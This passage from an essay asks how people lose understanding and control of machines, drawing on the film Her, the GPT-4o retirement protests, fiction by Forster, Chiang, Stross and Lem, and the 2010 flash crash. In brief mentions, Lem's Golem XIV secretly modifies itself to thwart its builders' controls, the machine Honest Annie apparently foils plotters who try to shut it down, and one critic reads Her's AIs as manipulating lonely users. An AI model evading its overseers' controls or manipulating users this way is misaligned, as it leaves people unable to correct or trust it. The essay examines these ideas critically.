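Theodore's loss of understanding doesn't cause his loss of control. He would have been just as powerless if he had known exactly where Samantha was going and why. He can explain quite well why his marriage to Catherine failed. He hid his feelings and left her alone in the relationship, but knowing this doesn't bring her back. Samantha, by contrast, did what he asked at first, even though he couldn't explain how she worked. When the systems leave, they don't attack anyone or ask permission. Samantha does ask Theodore to let her go, but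 she is going whatever he says.

### Kurzweil's objections

Kurzweil (2013), in *Our personal AI companions of the future*, admired the film for making it believable that people could love a program. He dated the rude video-game character and the freckle-sized cameras to about 2020, the flat screens to 2014, and Samantha to 2029, his usual date for human-level AI. He thought it unrealistic that she had no body, since engineers who could build her could easily project an image of her onto Theodore's retinas and simulate her touch.

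He also thought Samantha developed much too fast. By his law of accelerating returns, a human-level AI in 2029 would roughly double in capability each year, but the story seems to take a year or less. If she had started with one conversation at a time and doubled that number every year, she would have needed 13 years to reach 8,192. To get there in one year, she would have needed to double it every four weeks.

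But the number of conversations may be a poor measure of her growth. A person reading one name a second would take 50 hours to finish Samantha's book of names, so she read it about nine million times as fast. If she could talk at a similar speed, more than 8,000 conversations at a human pace would have used less than a thousandth of her capacity on the day Theodore installed her. She may have been able to hold that many all along and only later wanted to.

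The upgrade that lets the systems run without matter is harder to fit into Kurzweil's timetable. But the systems wrote it themselves, and Good expected this kind of self-improvement to cause an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's objection depends on a guess that capability would keep doubling every year after machines had taken over their own design.

Kurzweil found the departure unconvincing too. He argued that Samantha could keep up her relationship with Theodore using a trivial part of her capacity, and that Theodore still needed an assistant and a therapist. He also asked why all the systems had to leave their human partners at once. How quickly she read the names supports his first point, since it suggests Theodore never took up much of her attention.

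Samantha may not have found human conversation unbearably slow, because she could do something else during the pauses, as she had evidently been doing with thousands of others. The pauses could still have seemed long to her, which would fit her image of words drifting apart. To a mind running a million times as fast as a person's, a one-second pause would last eleven and a half days.

A more persuasive reply is that people often don't do things that would take little effort. Most adults could find ten minutes a month to write to their best friend from primary school, but few do. Kurzweil assumes that Samantha would still want the job Theodore bought her for. However, she says she still loves him and wishes she could stay, which counts against this reply.

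Samantha might have left a copy of herself, or some small part, to keep Theodore company. But Watts has told her that nobody is the same as they were a moment ago, and that trying to be is too painful. A copy simple enough to be happy with Theodore would have to keep trying not to change, and a copy that was free to grow would presumably leave too. This is probably the best defence of the ending, but it doesn't explain why every system leaves at the same time. Samantha says her experiences made her who she is, and the other systems had different experiences with different owners, so one would expect at least a few to stay.

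A defender could also say that a superhuman mind's reasons are bound to seem unconvincing to people, but that argument would excuse any ending. Sandberg complained about this sort of appeal to the unknowable.

Kurzweil ended the review with his usual answer, that people will merge with their machines. He considered the distinction between computers inside and outside the body arbitrary, and counted smartphones as part of the merging. By that standard, Theodore already had an excellent enhancement in Samantha, whom he heard through an earpiece, and he lost it when she left. Merging would not help people keep up if the machine part had wishes of its own and could leave.

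### Darker and gentler readings

In his blog post *The singularity paradox*, Richard Coyne offers a much darker interpretation of the film. In it, the operating systems lure lonely people into "an empathy trap", feed on their experience and merge into a single mind that eventually takes over the universe. He acknowledges that he chooses to read the film this way.

Some details support Coyne's reading. Samantha reads advice columns because she wants to be as complicated as the people in them, and she tells Theodore that he helped her discover her ability to want. She does learn from people and then leave them. But the film shows no sign of a takeover, and Jonze's stage directions describe her as hurt, anxious and hard on herself, which would be odd if he meant her feelings to be a trick. Coyne's reading is probably wrong about the film, but someone in Theodore's position couldn't rule it out,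 because they would have only Samantha's voice to judge by, and a skilled manipulator might sound the same.

Reviewers mostly saw a gentler story. Film Comment's *Film of the Week* welcomed the film's lack of a terrible warning, and suggested that human love might not be able to keep up with machines that became better people than we are. Washington Free Beacon's *‘Her’ Review* contrasted Jonze with Kurzweil, who expected AI to bring humanity a glorious new chapter, and the writer James Barrat, who expected a speedy end. In Jonze's version nothing changes, and AI leaves people, just as everyone else they have loved has.

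Jonze's own statements fit these gentler readings better. He told SBS (2014) that the idea first came to him about ten years earlier, when he exchanged messages with a program online. He felt a buzz because it seemed to be listening, but he soon noticed that it was only parroting things it had heard. He told Little White Lies he thought it might have been Alicebot, an early chatbot. He later imagined a man having a relationship with a similar but fully conscious program. *Spike Jonze imagines the future of artificial intelligence* (Iezzi, 2013) reports that he read Kurzweil and other writers on machine consciousness, but cared less about scientific authenticity than about what suited the relationship. In GBH's *Spike Jonze opens his heart for Her* (2013), an interviewer asked him about larger themes, and he objected that such intellectual questions were only half the story.

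This helps explain the ending. Well before Samantha leaves, Theodore tells her that the hard part of marriage is growing without growing apart. Jonze needed one partner to outgrow the other, so Samantha had to leave, whether or not a real AI would have a reason to. Her departure is poor evidence about what machines would do. The earlier scenes are more useful because they show several different ways of losing track of a machine, such as not checking its work, not knowing what it does elsewhere, and not having the concepts to follow it.

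### A world that carries on

Hanson was irritated by people who praised the film as a realistic portrayal of AI. In *Her Isn't Realistic*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared it to a version of *Titanic* in which the iceberg makes a big hole in the ship, but the passengers just walk around it and enjoy the fresh air. In *Her*, Theodore pays a small amount for a mind more powerful than most human ones and mainly chats with it. He and his friends keep their well-paid jobs.

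Theodore's job is an especially odd one to have survived. He writes affectionate letters from a few notes and photographs, and Samantha can read, correct and select them in moments. His employer could presumably have bought a copy of the system and dismissed the whole office. Jonze doesn't raise the possibility, perhaps because a film about mass unemployment would have left less room for the love story.

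For this reason the film shows little of the step in Vinge's claim where people come to depend on machines they can't understand. Theodore depends on Samantha emotionally, but the city doesn't depend on her or the other systems for food, power or money. After the systems leave, he dictates a letter to Catherine, and his old software transcribes and sends it. He and his friend Amy, whose operating system has also left, sit on the roof and watch the sun come up over a city that still works. If the systems had spent the year running the electricity grid and the banks, people might have woken up to a disaster, even if the systems had left just as kindly.

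### The film and real AI companions

*Her* is more realistic about emotional dependence, and people in the AI industry have often compared the film with their own products. Altman alluded to it on X in May 2024, when OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind ‘Her,’ Warns of ‘Manipulative’ AI Chatbot Design* reports that OpenAI introduced the model with a voice allegedly based, without her consent, on that of Scarlett Johansson, who played Samantha. OpenAI denied the allegation. Film Stories' *What OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gets wrong about his favourite film* quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who reported in 2025 that Altman had held up *Her* throughout OpenAI's history as what the company should build.

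So the resemblance between Samantha and later chatbots is weak evidence that Jonze foresaw them, since at least one developer was apparently trying to copy her. PopMatters' *In Love with ‘Her’ Hallucination in Our Era of Rising AI* likewise calls the film far more influential than predictive. Jonze thinks the likeness is limited. Gizmodo reported that at a conference in June 2026 he said he had wanted audiences to feel that Samantha had autonomy, whereas today's chatbots are pattern-recognition systems. He described AIs that pretend to be human as manipulative.

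People have nevertheless grieved for them. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025 in favor of GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored it within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for practical purposes such as work. One user wished for a chance to say goodbye to "Hugh", and another insisted that a companion called Rui would not be Rui on any other model. A third used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. This practical kind of loss hardly comes up in the film.

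*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used an AI model to sort them. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 29% appealed to users' rights. Only about 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Both studies cover people who chose to protest in public, so they can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

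*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a survey in which users of Replika, an AI companion app, imagined various losses. They expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, but less than a pet. In a Reddit community for people with AI partners, described in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), one user grieved because their companion was nothing like itself on GPT-5. In another account, GPT-5 told a user that it was not the same companion.

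OpenAI also switched models on users while GPT-4o was still available. According to Wu, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service might change models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. A user could therefore confide in one model while believing she was talking to another. Like Theodore, she would not know something that someone else knew and could have told her.

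The users who lost GPT-4o were better off than Theodore in one respect. A company had removed their model, so they knew whom to complain to, and they got it back for six months. Theodore had nobody to complain to, because his AI had outgrown him and chosen to leave.

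## Stories of people who depend on machines they cannot understand

The city in *Her* did not need Samantha, but other writers have imagined people who rely on machines or enhanced minds for nearly everything. They have worked out how this might turn out badly or fairly well.

### A machine that nobody can mend

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a world whose people live alone in small underground rooms. A single worldwide Machine supplies their air, light, food, music and conversation. Vashti, a lecturer, works it by pressing buttons, and her thick Book lists which one to press in any situation. Like the microwave owner, she can predict what each button will do and notice when the result is bad. She has much less choice, though. She would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world.

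The Machine in Forster's "The Machine Stops" is no cleverer than the people who use it. Its human designers left full directions, and each of their successors learned a portion. As people got better at their own duties, they understood less of their neighbours', until nobody understood the whole. Forster described this as "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The Machine runs for a very long time on understanding spread across many people, which real economies also rely on.

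Then the repairs begin to fail. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to deal with them shortly. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that such complaints must go through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. Eventually she accepts the sighs as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. They become angry only when their beds stop arriving, and the committee then confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. They appreciate its frankness and agree to wait. When the light dims and the air turns foul, people in Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works. Communications fail soon afterwards, then light and air, and the people underground die.

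For most of the story they can tell good results from bad, but they can no longer repair the Machine. Because complaining achieves nothing, they gradually stop minding the faults. They have also given up things that might have helped. The authorities abolished the respirators that let people visit the surface, and hardly anyone objected. One admired lecturer tells his audience to beware of first-hand ideas and to learn about the French Revolution from what ten thinkers thought of one another's opinions.

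Vashti's son Kuno has been to the surface and met exiles living there, whom everyone below assumes to be dead. Only these exiles, who have already stopped depending on the Machine, survive, and Kuno dies believing that they will carry on without it.

The collapse in Forster's "The Machine Stops" is total because the whole planet shares one Machine and one system for mending it. With a thousand separate Machines, a few cities might have died and the rest might have learned from their failure. Forster hints at this when the door of Vashti's room, which works on its own simple hinge, still opens after everything else has failed.

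### Science in translation

*Catching crumbs from the table*, which Chiang (2000) published in *Nature*, is written as an editorial from the future. The editors last received a report of original research 25 years earlier. Metahumans, whose parents chose a gene therapy before their children's brains began to form, now dominate science. They share their findings by digital transfer between minds, which ordinary brains cannot use, so human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers.

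Human scientists have therefore become interpreters. Some decipher old metahuman papers, and experiments have confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old work on the genetics of tissue matching. Others take metahuman appliances apart to find out what physical principles they use. A third group studies a metahuman laboratory under the Gobi Desert by measuring the neutrinos it gives off. Their detector is also a metahuman device, and nobody in the group can explain how it works.

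The humans in Chiang's story can still use the new technology and test some of what they read about it. They can no longer hope to make an original discovery, but they come to no physical harm. The editorial assures its readers that humans live in an economy of abundance and face no danger of extinction, since there is no evidence that metahumans compete with them. But people who can barely read metahuman publications would be poorly placed to find such evidence. Everyone's safety depends on the abundance, and Chiang never explains why it continues.

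In the story, the parents of a metahuman child can let the child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or they can forbid it, which to the child is like growing up in solitary confinement. Hardly any parents still choose the therapy that makes a child metahuman.

Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain a superior mind's concepts to people. Chiang's story suggests two reasons. Too much may get lost in translation, and the superior minds may not try very hard to explain, since they seldom think about human concerns. The second seems more likely to matter in practice. The editorial proposes that human researchers take advantage of this inattention by looking for a treatment that would upgrade adults gradually, an idea metahumans might never think of exploring.

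### An economy that people cannot join

In *Accelerando* (2005), Stross gave his characters much less friendly successors. By the 2070s, a set of resource-allocation algorithms called Economics 2.0 has made capitalism obsolete. Money now measures originality, meaning whatever lets one party outmanoeuvre another. Machines are taking Mercury, Venus and Mars apart and turning them into computers.

Sirhan, a young man who lives in a city floating in Saturn's atmosphere, explains why people could not adapt. Some copied their minds into computers, where they could run faster and duplicate themselves, but they still thought like humans, and the value of their work kept falling. Under capitalism, a worker with obsolete skills could invest her savings and retrain. An unaided human cannot work out how to invest in Economics 2.0, and Sirhan compares retraining for it to retraining as a seagull. People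 can add enough software to themselves to take full part, but this replaces their continuous consciousness with a log of bids and requests between programs. In Stross's version of Kurzweil's merger, the result can keep up with the machines but is no longer a person.

Sirhan's grandmother Pamela remembers starvation among plenty and forced conversions, and calls the new beings the "Vile Offspring". Many people have fled to Saturn. Sirhan is preparing a comet that could carry billions of stored minds to another star. Distance may protect them, because beings like the Vile Offspring prefer to stay close to their sun, where they can exchange messages quickly.

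*Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) treats the novel as a thought experiment about what an economy is for. Sirhan's grandfather Manfred gives his inventions away because he expects scarcity to end within a decade. He is partly right, since the new economy becomes fabulously rich, but it no longer serves human needs as economies always had. Marszalski concludes that joining it would be suicidal from a human point of view.

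The refugees understand the outline of Economics 2.0 fairly well. Sirhan can explain in a few minutes why it beat capitalism and why it is dangerous, and he knows enough to tell people to leave. The refugees suffer because they can't earn a living in it, and a full explanation of how it works would not have helped them.

People could still gain from trading with machines that are better at everything, but the gain might not cover the price of food, especially if a richer buyer wants to turn the farmland into computers.

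### A lecture on why the audience cannot follow

Lem introduced *Golem XIV* in *Imaginary Magnitude* and published it in full in 1981. It is a set of lectures by a military computer, with introductions and an afterword by fictional humans. The Pentagon spends $276 billion on machines to plan its wars, but they turn to philosophy instead. One of them, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and the government lends it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the inquiry, a professor testifies that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave, a claim very close to Wiener's. Golem had also thwarted its builders' controls by secretly changing itself.

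Golem tells its audience that they can't follow it because they can't reach its level and it can't fully come down to theirs. It loses what it wanted to convey when it simplifies its ideas. It compares this to passing a leviathan through the eye of a needle, which is possible if the leviathan first shrinks to the size of a flea.

Golem also argues that people can't see where their own understanding ends, just as a traveller can circle the globe for ever without reaching an edge, and only an observer outside the surface can see that it is finite. This is a clever answer to Deutsch, because it means people could reach a limit without noticing. But the comparison is weaker than Golem suggests, since Eratosthenes estimated the size of the earth from shadows more than two thousand years before anyone left it. People might likewise find signs of their own limits from within, for example if a machine's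 predictions kept coming true while every attempt to explain them failed.

Golem then offers humanity three futures. In one, people use what a higher intelligence discovers without understanding it, and become its permanent wards. They could instead raise their own intelligence, but only by giving up what makes them human. Or they could refuse both and stagnate, aware of what they are missing. In *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych*, Palm compares this forecast with the ideas of Kurzweil, Bostrom and Vinge.

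All this is still in the future in the story, where nobody relies on Golem for food or power and people need only worry about what it might do to them. The story's fictional editor thinks they are safe because Golem does not want to rule anyone, but the afterword is less reassuring. A more powerful machine called Honest Annie stopped answering people soon after her builders switched her on. When a group of plotters tries to destroy the machines, their plans keep going wrong. The narrator suspects that Annie has been brushing them away like flies, and that she might have started swatting if they had come closer to success. Then both machines leave. People have survived because they were not much of a nuisance, but that was poor protection, since they could not know how much Annie would put up with.

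Lem later wrote that most of Golem's views were his own, stated more emphatically, and that readers should not take its parting from humanity entirely seriously. A patient reader can follow the lectures because a human wrote them. Lem could only suggest deeper thoughts through the fictional editor's remark that much of what Golem said would make no sense to anyone alive.

### How Vinge kept his characters human

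Writers who take superhuman minds seriously run into this difficulty. The first story Vinge sold in the United States, published in 1966, was about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence. He later recalled proposing a sequel about an amplified human. The editor, John W. Campbell, replied that Vinge could not write that story and neither could anyone else.

In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge regretted that the interstellar empires he loved to write about now seemed to belong to a post-human age. He still thought a great disaster, like the nuclear war in his *Omni* column, could prevent that age. He said readers of technically careful science fiction can often spot the device that keeps the background understandable, such as superhuman minds not having arrived yet or something that keeps them out of the story.

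Vinge's best-known device is the galaxy of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of nature vary by region. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and machines never become much cleverer than people. Both limits relax further out, and godlike minds called Powers live in the outermost region. Vinge could therefore choose how clever the machines in a scene would be by choosing where to set it. In 1998 he called the Zones a playing field for trying out different possibilities for superhuman minds. In the Slow Zone, technical progress runs out after a few hundred years, and people look back on the present as the "era of failed dreams".

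*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place in such a region, about 30,000 years before the earlier book. Vinge said in Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* that the novel shows what the universe would be like if the technological optimists were wrong. Nobody in the novel can solve very large software problems, much as in his half-joking counterpoint to Moore's law.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips the event. Its characters have spent long periods inside spheres where time stands still, and they come out to find that everyone else has vanished. The people who entered their spheres last own the most advanced machines, but even they missed whatever happened and can only argue about whether humanity rose to a higher state or something killed it.

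Vinge therefore mostly avoided describing in his novels what he claimed people could not understand, so a reader who finds his fictional futures easy to follow has no reason to conclude that the real one would be.

### What a story is evidence of

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky warned against treating stories as if they had happened. Even someone who mentions *The Terminator* only to say that real AI will be different is still using the film as a starting point. He also noted that a forecaster has to divide belief among many possibilities, while a storyteller must choose one. To illustrate the conflict, he wrote a parody in which the hero entering an alien spacecraft has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20% chance of carrying an iron crowbar.

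The details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to come true. If a plot needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Yet readers tend to find a future with named committees and faulty beds easier to believe in than a bare statement that the system will fail.

Writers also choose futures that make good plots, a tendency Bostrom called "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. A novel in which people depend on incomprehensible machines for three centuries and nothing goes wrong would be dull, however probable that future was, and one in which everybody dies in the first minute would have little story to tell. Writers therefore favour trouble that unfolds slowly enough for somebody to witness it, and machines that a person can argue with. Forster, Chiang, Stross and Lem also needed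 a narrator who could tell readers what was going on, so each probably makes his world look easier to understand than it would be.

The stories also turn out differently, and nobody could estimate how likely any outcome is by counting their endings. Forster's is the only one in which the loss of understanding itself causes most of the harm. Understanding everything might not have saved the livelihoods of Sirhan's people, and Chiang's scientists live in comfort although they understand very little.

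A story can still show that a scenario is coherent, but this is a weak test because a writer can leave out whatever doesn't fit. Chiang, for example, did not have to say who keeps the abundance going. Stories are more useful for suggesting a mechanism that people can look for elsewhere. Forster's suggestion that people might get used to each fault as it appeared challenges the assumption that they would notice a failing system and repair it in time. His story only makes this mechanism easy to picture, but later evidence from the sociologist Diane Vaughan makes it credible. She found something like it at NASA, where engineers had come to accept damage to the seals on the space shuttle's boosters before the Challenger disaster of 1986.

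Fiction is also good at conveying what a future might feel like. An economist could report that parents had stopped choosing an enhancement for their children, but Chiang shows why they would stop.

### How stories shape what people expect

For their 2019 paper *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about intelligent machines and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then stop needing one another, as Vashti and her friends nearly have. They also hope to gain power through machines but fear that the machines will rebel. Cave and Dihal argued that control connects each hope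 to its fear. None of the fears is specifically about failing to understand, which suggests that people don't commonly take Vinge's worry from stories.

With Kate Coughlan, they then asked 1,078 people in Britain how they felt about these eight ideas. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. They may well have got that idea from films, but this kind of survey doesn't measure where people learned what they think.

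Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to measuring the influence of films in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). They found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have persuaded them, or people who already worried about such machines may have been more likely to watch the films.

Vinge told Salon that the people who build the machines had picked up the habit of inventing scenarios from science fiction, which made it hard for a novelist to stay ahead of them. When he published *True Names*, his 1981 story about people who live much of their lives on a computer network, a friend thought it was too far out, but when she reread it four years later she found it too conventional.

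## Systems that no single person understands today

Some people think everyone already depends on systems beyond human understanding. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference told him the gentlest kind of Singularity had happened centuries ago. In that version, people and their machines gradually come to work as one large organism.

In the 1998 exchange between Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan said he had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he concluded that companies were already superintelligences. A human chief executive makes the final decision, but many people have processed the information behind it. Sullivan credited language, money, writing and law, which let strangers work together for years on something like a Moon landing and then disband. He expected direct links between brains to transform individual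 lives but to add little to what large groups could do.

Alexander Chislenko took a gloomier view. He wrote that the Singularity had already arrived for most people, who had never tried to understand how their civilisation was changing, and that the future would confuse them about as much but move faster. He may well have been right about them, but their confusion is weak evidence that nobody could understand these changes.

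The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued in a half-serious blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi wrote that technology had grown exponentially, that even geniuses had failed to predict where it was going, and that inhuman minds had already arrived in the form of markets and bureaucracies. He didn't consider them intelligent in the ordinary sense, but he thought they calculated constantly, kept expanding, and treated even the people who worked in them as disposable.

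A handloom weaver in 1820 would have recognised much of this. She depended on a cotton market that nobody controlled, and nobody could have told her what her town would look like in fifty years. But she could have walked into the mill and asked someone to explain the power loom. Historians still argue about why the industrial revolution began in Britain, but no machine at the time was making discoveries that its owners couldn't follow. The argument is convincing that unpredictable change and dependence on vast systems are old. Vinge's claim, however, also requires minds that think better than humans do, and a cotton market isn't obviously one of those.

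### Knowledge that no one person holds

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explains how people can depend on an economy that nobody understands as a whole. The knowledge the economy needs is scattered among many people. One knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a ship is sailing half empty. No planner could collect all of this in time to use it.

Hayek used tin as an example. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and users of tin everywhere economise without knowing, or needing to know, which happened. The price of substitutes then rises too, and the effects spread through the economy. Hayek thought it a marvel that tens of thousands of people would move in the right direction when perhaps only a handful knew the cause.

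Their ignorance does no harm here because somebody near the mine knows what happened, and the price conveys what everyone else needs to know. But prices can also leave out important information. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) points out that market prices may not reflect the damage from carbon emissions. It also blames the 2008 financial crisis partly on central banks, which had reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing.

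Shalizi co-wrote the paper, which applies his old idea to AI. It describes large language models as a new social technology that, like a market or a bureaucracy, condenses more information than anyone could survey into something people can use. A woman who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi and his co-authors think that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from this, though they accept that more agent-like systems might exist one day.

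This fits a chatbot writing a cover letter. It fits the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem less well, because no earlier text contained the solution. Farrell and colleagues also wrote that making the models bigger would not turn them into agents, but developers have since trained the same kind of model to carry out long tasks on its own.

### Distributed understanding

A 747 has about six million parts, roughly half of them fasteners. No single person could explain them all, but nearly every part has somebody who can explain it. This is distributed understanding, in which different people understand different parts of a system and nobody understands the whole.

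This division of knowledge works because engineers agree on what each part must do for the others. The designer of a wing has to know how much the engine weighs and how much thrust it produces. She doesn't need to know what alloy the turbine blades contain, and she can find someone who does if it becomes important. Between them, the people at Boeing could predict, explain, check and repair the aircraft, so what Sullivan described is not quite the loss of understanding that Vinge feared.

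The arrangement can decay when people leave, as it does in Forster's story. In the early 2000s, the American nuclear weapons programme needed to make more of a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process from the few records, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern suppliers were removing from one of the ingredients. The original makers hadn't known this either, although they had run the process successfully for years.

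A trained neural network has this kind of gap from the start. Engineers can explain the chips it runs on, the data and the training method, but nobody can yet examine the finished network and fully explain why it gave a particular answer. If an airline let such a network decide when to replace engine parts, an accident investigator could trace a bad decision from the mechanic to the maintenance department to the network, but would find nobody who could fully explain why the network made it.

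One unexplained part need not make a system unsafe, since organisations have always depended on people whose minds nobody can fully explain. No airline knows what happens in a pilot's brain, so it tests her, licenses her and seats another pilot beside her. It could treat an AI in much the same way. But people know a great deal about how pilots fail, partly because they are human themselves. Pilots also differ from one another, so if one misreads an instrument, the next probably won't, whereas a thousand copies of the same network could all make the same mistake at once.

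### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

People can also fail to understand how a system's parts interact, even when somebody understands each part. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered so fast that the event became known as the flash crash. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

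Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the share prices of 500 large companies, had shrunk by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

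Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms avoid holding much for long, so at 2:41 their computers began selling the contracts again, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster under the 9% rule. By the end of 2:44 the price had dropped about 3%. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

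At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

By then individual shares were affected too. Many firms' trading programs had stopped automatically because prices had moved so far, and their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. With so few buyers left, some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

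The agencies published preliminary findings after 12 days and their full report on 30 September, 147 days after a fall that had lasted about four and a half minutes. They blamed a very large automatic sale in an already fragile market, and the way the fund's program had interacted with everyone else's. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

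### What still divided the investigators

Almost five years after the crash, the futures regulator named Navinder Sarao, who traded from his house in London, as someone it thought had helped cause it. CFTC (2015) accused him of using a program that placed four to six huge sell orders at a time, kept them far enough from the market price that nobody would accept them, and then cancelled nearly all of them. According to the complaint, these orders, worth close to $200 million in total, had put downward pressure on the price for over two hours before the crash.

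Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, then examined the complete record of E-mini orders millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders so far from the market price had little or no effect on later prices, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. Gandel (2016), in *Man Facing 380 Years in Jail Probably Didn’t Cause the Flash Crash*, quotes Eric Hunsader of the data firm Nanex, who thought Sarao had played a small part, like "a pinch of salt" in a cake.

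The CFTC kept its claim when it settled the case. A commentary in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* objected that Sarao had done the same thing thousands of times, so his conduct couldn't explain what was special about that day. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the same conduct may cause serious harm only when the market is unusually fragile.

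Researchers also disagreed about the machinery of the market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse by grabbing the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could. They wanted to estimate what this cost other traders but couldn't, because the regulator had shut off academic access to the data. Some traders normally keep prices in line by buying in one market and selling in another. Menkveld and Yueshen's evidence, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggests that this activity broke down, which left the fund selling to the buyers in a single market.

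Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that, from about the start of the crash, reports of trades in a popular fund that tracks the same 500 companies arrived later and later, so traders were looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark the trades as late, and prices recovered straight afterwards. The delay might have frightened traders away, or it might have been a result of the rush to trade. So it isn't certain that the five-second pause ended the crash.

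All these investigators had far better records than most historians get, but they lacked the instructions inside most of the trading programs and could not rerun the day with one thing changed. None of the machines involved was close to superhuman. The fund's selling rule was short, and its users presumably understood it, but they didn't foresee what it would do among thousands of other programs.

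Anybody could still see that Accenture wasn't worth a cent a share. The exchanges could undo the worst trades, and the regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares within months. A pause doesn't require anyone to understand what is going on. That makes it an easy form of control, but only because a market can stop for a few seconds without hurting anybody.

### Too fast to watch

The flash crash was slow compared with many events in the same markets. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for very short crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day.

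Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in trouble. Johnson and colleagues found that extreme price moves became much more common at about that timescale and below, and inferred that only machines were reacting to one another at those speeds. Prices alone couldn't confirm this, since they don't show who was trading. Golub, Keane and Poon had offered a more ordinary explanation in 2012. They attributed most such crashes to a type of order, allowed by American trading rules, that trades on one exchange without waiting for a check on prices elsewhere.

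On either explanation, nobody can step in during an event that lasts half a second, and few investors would have noticed one. This is an extreme case of Wiener's worry that human criticism is too slow. People can only set limits beforehand and study the records afterwards.

### Software that outgrows its makers

On 8 July 2015, United Airlines grounded its flights, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for several hours and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website went down. The failures were unrelated technical faults, though some people suspected an attack. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman (2016) opens his book *Overcomplicated* with that day. He argues that many technologies have become too complex for even their makers to fully understand.

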